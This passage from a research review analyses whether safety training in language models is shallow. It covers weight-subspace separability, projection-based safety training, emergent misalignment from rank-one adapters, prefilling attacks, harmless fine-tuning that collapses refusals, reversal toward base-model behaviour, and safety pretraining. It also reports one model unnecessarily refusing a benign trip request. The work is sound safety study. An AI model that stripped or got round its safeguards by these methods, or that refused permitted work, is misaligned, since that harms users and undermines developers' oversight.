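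On this reading, a small part of a trained model can be necessary for refusals and fairly specific to them, even though most of what refusing requires also serves other purposes. This also fits Orgad and colleagues' finding that a tiny set of weights can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient for it. The studies do conflict with the stronger claim in *LSSF* that the safety subspace is isolated from the model's general capabilities.

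The linear tests leave several possibilities open. The smallest projection Ponkshe and colleagues tested used 1 per cent of the directions, which is 40 for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. A few safety-specific directions could be among those 40, even if most of them serve general learning, or could lie outside the leading directions. Arazzi and colleagues acknowledge that their cosines don't exclude a larger shared subspace that covers several domains.

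Two sets of activations can occupy overlapping subspaces and still be perfectly linearly separable. Ponkshe and colleagues found this kind of overlap between activations from harmful and harmless prompts. For example, suppose harmful prompts produce the activations (1, 1) and (1, −1), and harmless ones produce (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each pair spans the whole plane, so the overlap is 1, the maximum, but the first number is always positive for harmful prompts and negative for harmless ones.

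The separation may also be nonlinear. Arazzi and colleagues trained a network that lowered average attack success from about 70 to 13 per cent while keeping 88 per cent of domain knowledge, although no single direction fitted all the adapters. On 14 adapters published by others, harmful and coherent answers fell only from 49.2 to 34.9 per cent. A nonlinear correction can therefore work without a common direction, but it is less reliable on adapters unlike those it was trained on. It also doesn't divide ΔW into a safety part and a remainder, since it depends on the adapter as a whole.

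### Training that builds separability in

Instead of looking for a separate safety part afterwards, developers can try to create one during training. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, do this by keeping each step of safety training at right angles to directions that matter for other abilities. Let L_i be the model's loss (its average error) on a small set of examples for ability i, and g_i the gradient of that loss. A small weight change Δ gives

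L_i(θ + Δ) ≈ L_i(θ) + ⟨g_i, Δ⟩,

where ⟨g_i, Δ⟩ is the inner product, which is zero for vectors at right angles. A step at right angles to every g_i therefore leaves these losses unchanged to a first approximation. If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length one that span the g_i, and g is the safety gradient, the method uses

g − U(Uᵀg)

in place of g. For example, if g is (3, 4) and the only protected direction is (1, 0), the new gradient is (0, 4). Among all directions that satisfy the constraint, this one reduces the safety loss fastest.

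The table gives scores after DPO on safety data, with and without the projection. Higher is better in every column.

| Model | Resistance to harmful requests (StrongReject) | Instruction following (IFEval) | Factual questions (SimpleQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before DPO | 44.8 | 64.3 | 3.3 |
| After DPO | 63.6 | 63.2 | 1.6 |
| After DPO with projection | 72.6 | 63.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B before DPO | 56.6 | 67.3 | 1.9 |
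| After DPO | 97.7 | 41.2 | 0.3 |
| After DPO with projection | 85.9 | 63.8 | 3.1 |

In Llama, the projection preserved most of the model's instruction-following ability but somewhat reduced its resistance to harmful requests. In Qwen, it improved both safety and factual accuracy compared with ordinary DPO. The main experiments protected only two directions, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness. Protecting helpfulness alone did little for factual accuracy, so the method mainly protects the abilities that the developer chooses to represent.

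The guarantee also holds only for small steps. If a capability loss is θ₁ + θ₂², its gradient at zero is (1, 0), so a step along θ₂ counts as harmless. A step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.01, but a step of 1 raises it by 1. Sun and colleagues therefore recalculate the protected directions as training proceeds. When they kept the initial directions throughout Qwen's DPO training, its score on factual questions was 1.5, no better than without projection.

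Because the protected directions change between steps, the total update may not be at right angles to any of them. Suppose the first step is (0, 1) while the protected direction is (1, 0), and the second step is (1, 0) while the protected direction is (0, 1). Each step is at right angles to the direction protected at the time, but their sum, (1, 1), is at 45 degrees to both. Someone who has only the total update can't recover the safety part by projecting out the finished model's capability directions.

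## What separability shows about the depth of safety training

Small or low-rank updates are often taken as evidence that safety training is shallow. The argument has three steps:

1. Safety training changes a model's weights by a small or low-rank update.
2. Anyone can remove such an update and leave the rest of the model intact.
3. Safety training is therefore a thin layer over a model that is still unsafe.

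The first premise holds for LoRA by design, but updates from full supervised fine-tuning can have high rank. The second premise combines two claims: that the update can be removed, and that removing it leaves the rest of the model intact. Anyone who knows an update M can remove it, since W + M − M = W, but this is true of every M. For example, let W be the random numbers a model starts from, and let M be everything that pretraining added. Subtracting M gives back the random numbers exactly, but that doesn't show that pretraining is shallow. The second claim is about specificity, and the evidence for it in the previous section was mixed.

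Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would also depend on the false assumption that a small or low-rank change in the weights can only have a superficial effect.

### Low rank does not mean a small effect

Suppose the last layer of a small model receives the input (x₁, x₂, 1), where x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1. Its weight matrix has rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so the score for complying with a request is x₁ and the score for refusing is x₂. The model does whichever scores higher. Adding 3 to the last entry of the second row changes only one of the six weights, and the change has rank one. The score for refusing is now x₂ + 3, which is at least 2, and the score for complying is still at most 1, so the model refuses every request.

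If we instead double all the weights, the update has rank two, the maximum for this matrix, and is as large as the matrix itself. But both scores double, so the higher one stays higher and no decision changes.

Rank-one updates can also have broad effects in real language models. In earlier work, a single rank-one adapter produced the emergent misalignment described in the previous section in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) uses the same set-up and questions how robust the phenomenon is. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found that broad misalignment in Qwen2.5-32B fell almost to zero as the adapter's rank rose from 1 to 64, and that full fine-tuning produced none. Models with higher-rank adapters answered in code more often, but even among coherent prose answers the misaligned share fell from 15.8 to 3.1 per cent.

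Rank alone may not explain this trend, because the rank-64 adapters also fitted the training data better. Two smaller models showed little misalignment at any rank, and the comparison used only one random seed. Still, the lowest-rank change had the broadest effect, the opposite of the premise of the shallowness argument.

### Four measures of depth

"Shallow" can refer to at least four different things:

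- the size and spread of the change in the weights,
- the change in the model's internal computation,
- the number of output tokens that safety training affects, and
- the cost of reversing the behaviour without the base model.

Preference training often changes the weights by less than 1 per cent, and six directions per weight matrix were enough to restore one Llama model's measured safety.

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model gets nearly all its abilities from pretraining and that later training mainly affects how it uses them. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how much information is needed to adapt a model to a task, using the length of the shortest program that reaches a given performance with access to the model. Programs of a few kilobytes could adapt pretrained models to perform well at mathematics, translation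 or following instructions. But strong performance often required megabytes or gigabytes before post-training and less than a kilobyte after it. By this measure, post-training can contribute a lot even if the pretrained model could already be adapted to do the task. The paper did not test safety.

### What changes inside the model

The idea of safety as a thin layer owes much to *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). They took small models with known abilities, such as counting how often one letter occurs in a string, and fine-tuned them to count a different letter. In some of the fine-tuning data, the two counts always differed by the same amount. If every string has three more b's than a's, for example, a model that already counts a's can find the number of b's by adding three. It then correctly answers seven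 for a string with four a's and seven b's, but it also answers seven when there are four a's and only five b's.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues call such an addition a "wrapper". Removing a few weights or neurons, or training for a few more steps, often restored the old ability. They found supporting evidence in language models trained on simple children's stories. These experiments show that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour while leaving an old ability in place, but counting letters is a very different task from deciding which requests are harmful.

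*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) studied safety more directly, using an artificial language and Llama models. In the artificial language, the weight change from safety training acted strongly on unsafe inputs and hardly at all on safe ones, and the two kinds of input then produced separate clusters of activations. Inputs designed to get around the safety training produced activations like those of safe inputs, so the change barely acted on them. Scaling the change beyond its trained size made models trained with the weakest method more resistant to such inputs, while performance on safe inputs held up.

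The Llama models also showed separate clusters. However, the researchers compared pretrained models with finished chat models, so the difference includes everything learned in post-training.

More recent work separates a model's understanding of harm from its decision to refuse. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that moral concepts form during pretraining and survive alignment almost unchanged, apart from a rotation of the internal directions that represent them. Post-training adds a narrow mechanism for refusing. In OLMo models, replacing activations in the moral directions changed the model's judgements but barely affected its refusals. The refusal mechanism responds to different things in different model families.

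Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, reach a similar view by studying models that stopped refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data. When they decoded each layer's activations into words, the signal for refusing still rose through the network, but the signal for complying rose higher. They then copied activations from the safe model into the damaged one, at the position where the answer begins. Copying the final layer's activations restored 96.9 per cent of the original preference for refusing.

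This last result is weaker evidence than it looks. Only a normalisation step and one matrix lie between the final layer's activations and the scores for the next token. If fine-tuning hardly changed either, copying the final activations also copies the scores, no matter where in the network the damage occurred. The surviving refusal signal is better evidence that the model still recognises harmful requests.

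The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that localised refusal mechanisms support the view that some refusal behaviour is modular, but don't show that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

### How far into the answer the training reaches

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured depth along the answer. At each position in a harmful answer, they compared the next-token probabilities of an aligned model, p, with those of its base, q, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

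D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q),

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. It is zero if the models agree exactly. In Llama 2 and Gemma models, the divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. When the researchers supplied the start of a harmful answer, the aligned models went on to give harmful answers more than half the time, compared with almost never otherwise.

The base models could also appear safe without any safety training. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of harmful requests, but to only 2.1 per cent when its answer had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent. A base model has learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal, so safety training can succeed by changing only the opening words of an answer.

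A calculation illustrates why training tends to take this shortcut. Suppose the base model begins a refusal with probability 0.10 and the aligned model with probability 0.99. If the only options are to refuse or comply, the divergence between the models is about 2.2. Once a refusal has begun, the base might continue it with probability 0.95 and the aligned model with 0.99. The divergence is then only about 0.02, so there is little left to learn from the later tokens. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives this effect for supervised fine-tuning and DPO, whose gradients concentrate on the early positions.

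Different training can make safety training's effect on the output less shallow. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained a model on examples that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, which pushed the divergence deeper into the answer and often made the model harder to exploit. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with a version that presents the training data in stages. At positions 20 to 100, the average suppression of unsafe tokens was 3.3 with ordinary DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. A shallow effect therefore depends on the training method and doesn't follow from the update's rank.

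For models that reason before they answer, the effects of safety training may need to be measured in the reasoning rather than in the first tokens of the reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess the user's intent first, which diverges from its base model throughout the assessment. Overwriting the model's decision at the end of the assessment still made its replies safer or less safe, so a short stretch of text kept a strong influence. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that in current reasoning models, activations at the start of the reasoning already predict whether the model will refuse. Much of the apparent deliberation that follows has little influence on the answer.

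A model can also recognise harm deep into an answer without acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and examines the activations there. The longer a harmful answer had become, the more clearly these activations distinguished it from a harmless one. The activations of ordinary answer tokens gave a much weaker signal. Such a model's safety training would count as shallow if judged by its effect on output tokens, but not if judged by the model's internal computation.

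### What it costs to reverse the behaviour

VentureBeat (2025) reported that a small low-rank change made gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, behave much like a base model. Jack Morris, who made the change, said he had approximately recovered the base model's output distribution but was not claiming to have recovered its weights. If post-training added M to the base weights W, and Morris's change added N, the resulting weights are W + M + N, which equal W only if N = −M. Morris changed only a small part of the model, so post-training's changes elsewhere remained. Some assistant behaviour also remained.

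Reversal can even happen by accident. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned two instruction-following models on harmless examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the models answered unsafely, along with their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question.

| Training on harmless data | Llama 3.1 8B: unsafe answers | Llama 3.1 8B: MMLU | Qwen2.5 7B: unsafe answers | Qwen2.5 7B: MMLU |
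|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6 | 7.3% | 74.3 |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0 | 63.6% | 69.7 |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2 | 4.5% | 74.2 |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0 | 57.9% | 50.6 |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3 | 9.1% | 71.7 |

Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild compared with the loss of safety. That fits Qwen after 100 examples, but Llama lost nearly 14 points on MMLU. After 5,000 examples, Llama scored close to the 25 points expected from guessing, so the training had damaged much more than its refusals. The LoRA runs used different training settings, so the table can't isolate the effect of rank. It does show that how much general ability a model loses when its safety training is reversed depends heavily on how someone trains it, not only on how the developer made it safe.

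Conflict between the harmless data and safety doesn't explain the collapse on its own. The researchers also chose the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, and unsafe answers still exceeded 50 per cent.

The damage was also easy to undo. Ten safety examples reduced unsafe answers to zero after the 100-example runs, and fifty were enough after the 5,000-example runs. If being quick to reverse makes a change shallow, then the harmless fine-tuning that broke the refusals was shallow too. More plausibly, the model kept most of what it needed to refuse, and training in either direction mainly changed whether it did so.

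*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a more general explanation, called elasticity. It treats a language model as a compressor of its training data and examines how well the model compresses earlier data when new data are added. In the paper's theorem, the fit to a small alignment dataset changes faster than the fit to a large pretraining dataset, by a factor proportional to the ratio of the datasets' sizes. With a trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 million of alignment, the ratio is 10,000. But the theorem describes a model trained on all the data together and makes particular assumptions about how the data are distributed. Real models are trained on the datasets one after another, so the ratio is at best a rough guide to what they forget.

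To test the idea, Ji and colleagues saved models at several points in fine-tuning, then trained later models on the outputs of earlier ones and earlier models on the outputs of later ones. Training later models on earlier outputs always gave a lower training loss than the reverse, though sometimes only slightly, such as 0.1719 compared with 0.1721. The two directions used different texts, so part of the difference may come from how predictable those texts were.

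In the second experiment, models trained on a larger number of safe examples were safer at first but ended up less safe after training on unsafe examples. This rebound was stronger in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and in models with more pretraining. More safety training therefore does not necessarily make safety harder to reverse. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) models the rebound as a competition between the new training data and a force pulling the model back. The strength of that force depends on how narrow a range of answers the model has learned.

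### A geometric theory of alignment collapse

Safety often breaks down after harmless fine-tuning, and Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to explain why in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. If safety depends on only a few directions in the space of all weights, harmless fine-tuning should rarely affect it. A random change to a model with 3 billion weights has, on average, only one thirty-millionth of its squared size in any given set of 100 directions.

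Let θ\* be all the weights of the aligned model and Δθ a change to them. The theory assumes that the aligned model already gives every safe answer exactly the right probability. The loss of safety is then the KL divergence between the old and new answers, and for small changes it is approximately

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ.

The Fisher matrix F measures how quickly the probabilities of the model's answers change as the weights move in each direction. A small step does the most damage in the directions with the largest eigenvalues. Springer and colleagues say in an appendix that a weaker assumption would also be enough, namely that the loss near θ\* is at least about this large.

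Let P be the projection onto the most sensitive directions and g the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at θ\*. The alignment instability condition has three parts:

- F has a few large eigenvalues, and the rest add up to very little.
- The first step of fine-tuning almost avoids the sensitive directions, so Pg is close to zero.
- The gradient turns towards those directions as training proceeds, so that ‖F^½ P(∇g)g‖ ≥ γ for some positive γ.

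Here ∇g is the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. If t is the training time and the steps are very small, the weights follow

θ(t) − θ\* = −tg + ½t²(∇g)g + terms of order t³.

The first term avoids the sensitive directions, but the second doesn't.

Fine-tuning can reduce safety even when its initial gradient does not change the weights that safety depends on. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, which both start at zero. Safety depends only on b, with a loss of ½λb², and the fine-tuning loss is −a − cab, where c > 0. The fine-tuning gradient starts at (−1, 0), so training at first increases a and does not change b. Once a is positive, increasing b also lowers the fine-tuning loss, so training increases b too. After a short time t, a is about t and b is about ct²/2. The safety loss is then about λc²t⁴/8, so doubling a short training time multiplies it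 by about 16.

Springer and colleagues present this growth with the fourth power of time as their main result and call the degradation structurally inevitable under their condition. They prove that the weights' drift into the sensitive directions grows as about t², once this term outweighs any small initial overlap. But they don't prove that the safety loss grows as t⁴, because their estimate of that loss has an error of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t. An appendix that allows the sensitive directions to rotate during training has the same problem.

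A modified example shows that the gap matters. Suppose safety depends only on b − ca²/2, and the model is perfectly safe when this number is zero. At the starting point, the Fisher matrix and the fine-tuning gradient are the same as before, so all three parts of the condition hold. Training still moves b to about ct²/2, but a² is about t² by then, so the two terms cancel to leading order and the safety loss grows only as t⁸. This counterexample, an original and unpublished calculation, shows that the condition makes drift unavoidable, but the damage also depends on whether other weight changes compensate for it.

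The experiments support parts of the theory. Springer and colleagues estimated the Fisher matrix from 100 safe answers and found a few dominant eigenvalues in each part of the models. However, a matrix estimated from 100 samples has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, so the small sample partly guarantees its low rank.

They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B on seven datasets and calculated how much of each finished update lay in the sensitive directions. When all the weights were free to change, harmful data and bad medical or financial advice generally produced updates that overlapped more with these directions than harmless data did. With LoRA, the overlap was not clearly related to how harmful the data was. Llama's harmfulness score was 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA training on two of the harmless datasets, so fine-tuning did not always make the model less safe.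 The theory's distinctive predictions concern how strongly the gradient turns and how the damage grows with time, and the experiments did not measure either.

Guo and colleagues found that safety training made the largest Fisher eigenvalues about a hundred times smaller in most layers. Later harmless fine-tuning made the largest eigenvalue in part of the last layer 11.2 times larger, compared with 1.2 times for a general knowledge task. They conclude that fine-tuning makes a narrow path to refusal fragile.

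Part of this pattern may reflect how likely the model is to refuse. This version of the matrix uses gradients for a fixed refusal. If the model either refuses, with probability p, or complies, the squared gradient with respect to the refusal score is (1 − p)². Raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 makes this a hundred times smaller, and lowering p again makes it larger. But this effect doesn't explain why the eigenvalues in the middle layers kept shrinking while those in the last layer grew, so the location of the change still provides some information.

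### Safety introduced during pretraining

The shallowness argument holds only if an unsafe model existed before safety training. If a developer filters or rewrites the data from the start of pretraining, there may be no such checkpoint. The initial weights are random, so subtracting everything learned since would also remove the model's language ability. A model pretrained separately on unfiltered data can't replace the missing base, for the reason given in the first section. But if the developer adds safety data only late in pretraining, an earlier checkpoint exists, and the later update can be subtracted as usual.

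*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested models whose pretraining data had been filtered to remove documents flagged as related to dangerous biology. Their general abilities were unaffected, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning intended to restore the missing knowledge. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that six fine-tuning steps on harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent. The two results are not directly comparable, because learning a missing subject is harder than resuming answers about a familiar one. That difficulty is the main advantage of filtering, but filtering only protects against harms that depend on knowledge a developer can leave out.

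Other methods try to teach the model safe behavior during pretraining instead of keeping it ignorant. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) compares models with and without such pretraining, all of which had received safety instruction tuning. All were fairly safe at first. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the safety-pretrained models gave harmful answers only slightly more often, while the others lost much more of their safety.

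*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) adds regular reflections on safety to the pretraining text. Before any fine-tuning, its base models produced harmful completions in 2.92 or 1.01 per cent of tests, depending on the version, compared with 9.89 per cent for an ordinary base model. A base model is therefore not always unsafe, and recovering its exact weights would also recover this safety. The paper also reports that SafeLM, another safety-pretrained model, unnecessarily refused to plan a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style. *Safety Pretraining*, however, found no increase in unnecessary refusals in its own evaluation.

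Safety learned in pretraining can become a separable weight update if a developer transfers it to another model. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) does this by distillation, training one model to imitate the safe behaviour of another. Anyone with the receiving model's earlier checkpoint can subtract it from the new weights to isolate the update, however well the new behaviour withstands further fine-tuning.
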